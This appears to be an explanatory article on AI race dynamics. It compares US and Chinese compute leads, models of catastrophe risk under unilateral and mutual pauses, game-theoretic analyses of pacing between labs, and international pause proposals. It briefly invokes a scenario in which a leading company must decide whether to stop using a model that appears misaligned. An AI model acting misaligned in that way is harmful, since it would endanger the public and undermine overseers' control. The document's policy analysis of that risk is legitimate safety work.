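Parrack adds that labs might lose little speed by pacing themselves. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. Slowing down would also give US labs time to protect themselves from espionage. Parrack considers the lead illusory as long as another state could take most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights.

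Even if China caught up in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including some to defend against cyberattacks. If China put half of its compute into research and one US lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses. If three US labs each matched it, the ratio would be 15.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. By Parrack's ratios, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have more than a leading US lab if China's leading lab now holds less than 29% of the national total. The United States would then lose its advantage per lab, although it would keep its national one.

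Export controls might also fail during a US slowdown. If China's compute tripled relative to America's, a leading US lab's research would be only 8% faster than its Chinese counterpart's. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China will struggle to expand chip production quickly, but it is less certain about later years. It also notes that as AI takes over more research, labs with more chips can run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

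The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. In Gan's model, a leader with far more compute could recover, because a follower that moves ahead has nothing left to copy and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. In one simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months, the follower overtakes it, and the leader still reaches TED-AI first. Losing the lead temporarily would matter more if the follower could use it to do something decisive, such as a military or cyber operation, before the leader recovered.

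### How earlier plans budgeted a lead

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading US company is only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when it has to decide whether to stop using a model that appears misaligned. It makes up for the short lead with chips that the US government moves to it from the other American companies, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Parrack's first objection assumes the United States cannot pool compute this way.

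In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for dealing with misalignment by how much political will they need. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. Under Plan B, the US government treats lead time as a top security priority, which leaves one to three years for safety. Plan C relies on a company that is two to nine months ahead and willing to spend much of that lead. In Plan D, the company isn't willing, and the work falls to 10 to 30 concerned employees.

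The AI Futures Project's current estimate of 4 to 8 months falls within the range for Plan C. But that range describes a lead over less careful companies, including American ones. A company could be six months ahead of China and have almost no lead over its nearest American competitor.

### The rival's own risk

A leader that slows down without losing its lead may still not make the world safer, because its rival's models can also cause a catastrophe. Gan assumes that the rival's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe from either country's AI.

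| Leader's policy | Risk if the danger ends when either country reaches TED-AI | Part of that risk from the follower's AI | Risk if the follower continues to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute moved to safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken only from customers | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
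| Waiting period | 87% | 36 points | 97% |

The waiting period Gan tests lowers the risk from the leader's AI alone, from 75% to 68%, but raises the global risk. It slows the leader late in takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up when models are most dangerous. The case for extra months late in takeoff is therefore weaker when a careless rival is close behind.

If the leader keeps safety research at its usual 5%, global risk is lowest, at 57%, when capability research gets 2.5%. Cutting capability research to 0.85%, the least that keeps the leader ahead, gives the longest delay but raises the risk to 72%, most of it from the follower.

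The lower figures all assume that when the leader finishes, it can use TED-AI to remove the danger from the follower's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. If it can't, a one-sided pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. The follower's own safety work matters much more in that case. If its safety research were as productive as the leader's, the same pause would leave a risk of 62%.

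### When rivals respond

The follower in Gan's model copies but makes no decisions. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models three labs in one country that each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Each lab weighs only its own third of the risk that its speed adds to the industry. It will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the industry's total risk, H, by at least

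N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, d the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the threshold is about 0.083. If a common rule delayed all the labs together, a reduction of only 0.0025 would justify a month's delay, since one of them would still win the prize.

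When the labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The best rule that binds every lab lengthens takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If one lab alone adopts that rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, which delays their arrival at TED-AI by about two months on the research clock. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as when every lab follows the rule.

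Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so the model does not independently explain why they race that hard. It is more useful for comparing one lab's restraint with a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but leaves speed to each company. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. A country also could not adopt the 69-month rule while a foreign rival raced, because the rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

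In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without any rule requiring it. In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed g, and each company can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1. Catastrophe becomes possible when the more capable company's capability exceeds the level of safety. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

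The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no equilibrium keeps them level with safety.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A leader that slows down against a rival who will always race gets 0.3396 in the model's units, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Slowing down becomes the better choice if the leader expects the rival to slow down too once it catches up. The leader loses its lead, but both companies go slowly from then on.

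Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only after a lag, one can build a larger lead before its rivals react. For some levels of risk, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. A waiting period that also delayed public release would lengthen the lag, unless auditors told each company what its rivals had built.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) earlier studied companies that stop for good. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. When companies also doubt that their rival is rational, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Both papers are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and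 China.

### Extending the lead by agreement

If both countries pause, the leader keeps its lead. In Gan's model, a one-sided pause can last at most 12 months before the follower overtakes the leader, but a mutual pause can last longer. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the global risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI. If the follower then continues to TED-AI, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79%.

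Each country could gain by secretly resuming, so the other needs time to notice and respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. After two years, the leader would have less than half as long to respond as on the first day, even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

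A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens when the response time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

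Gan chose illustrative values for the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so these dates are not forecasts. But the response time shrinks because compute grows, and an agreement that also froze the two countries' stocks of chips would prevent this.

A large lead makes an agreement easier to keep. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. In the main example, an agreement would take longer than that to begin.

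### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democratic countries, and global coordination that includes authoritarian governments. Amodei expects that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital alignment work without giving up the US lead. In November, Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

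Lifland takes this to imply that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, although Amodei doesn't say so outright. No estimate of the US lead is as long as the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. Compute and copying might extend a six-month lead to a year or more, but not to a decade.

The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, therefore starts with the United States and China agreeing in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and frontier training takes place only in audited clusters. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and share everything except their models' weights. Lifland also mentions Plan S, a proposal from the Machine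 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

A five-year pause is much longer than Gan's main example can support. It would need cheaper monitoring, matched safety research, limits on chips, or some combination of these.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the United States paused first and negotiated afterwards, as Lifland proposes. In Gan's model, each month of its one-sided pause would shorten the time the follower needs to catch up by a month. After about five months, less than 6.9 months would remain, which is too little for a mutual pause to begin on the terms of the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the negotiators would have about eight and a half months.
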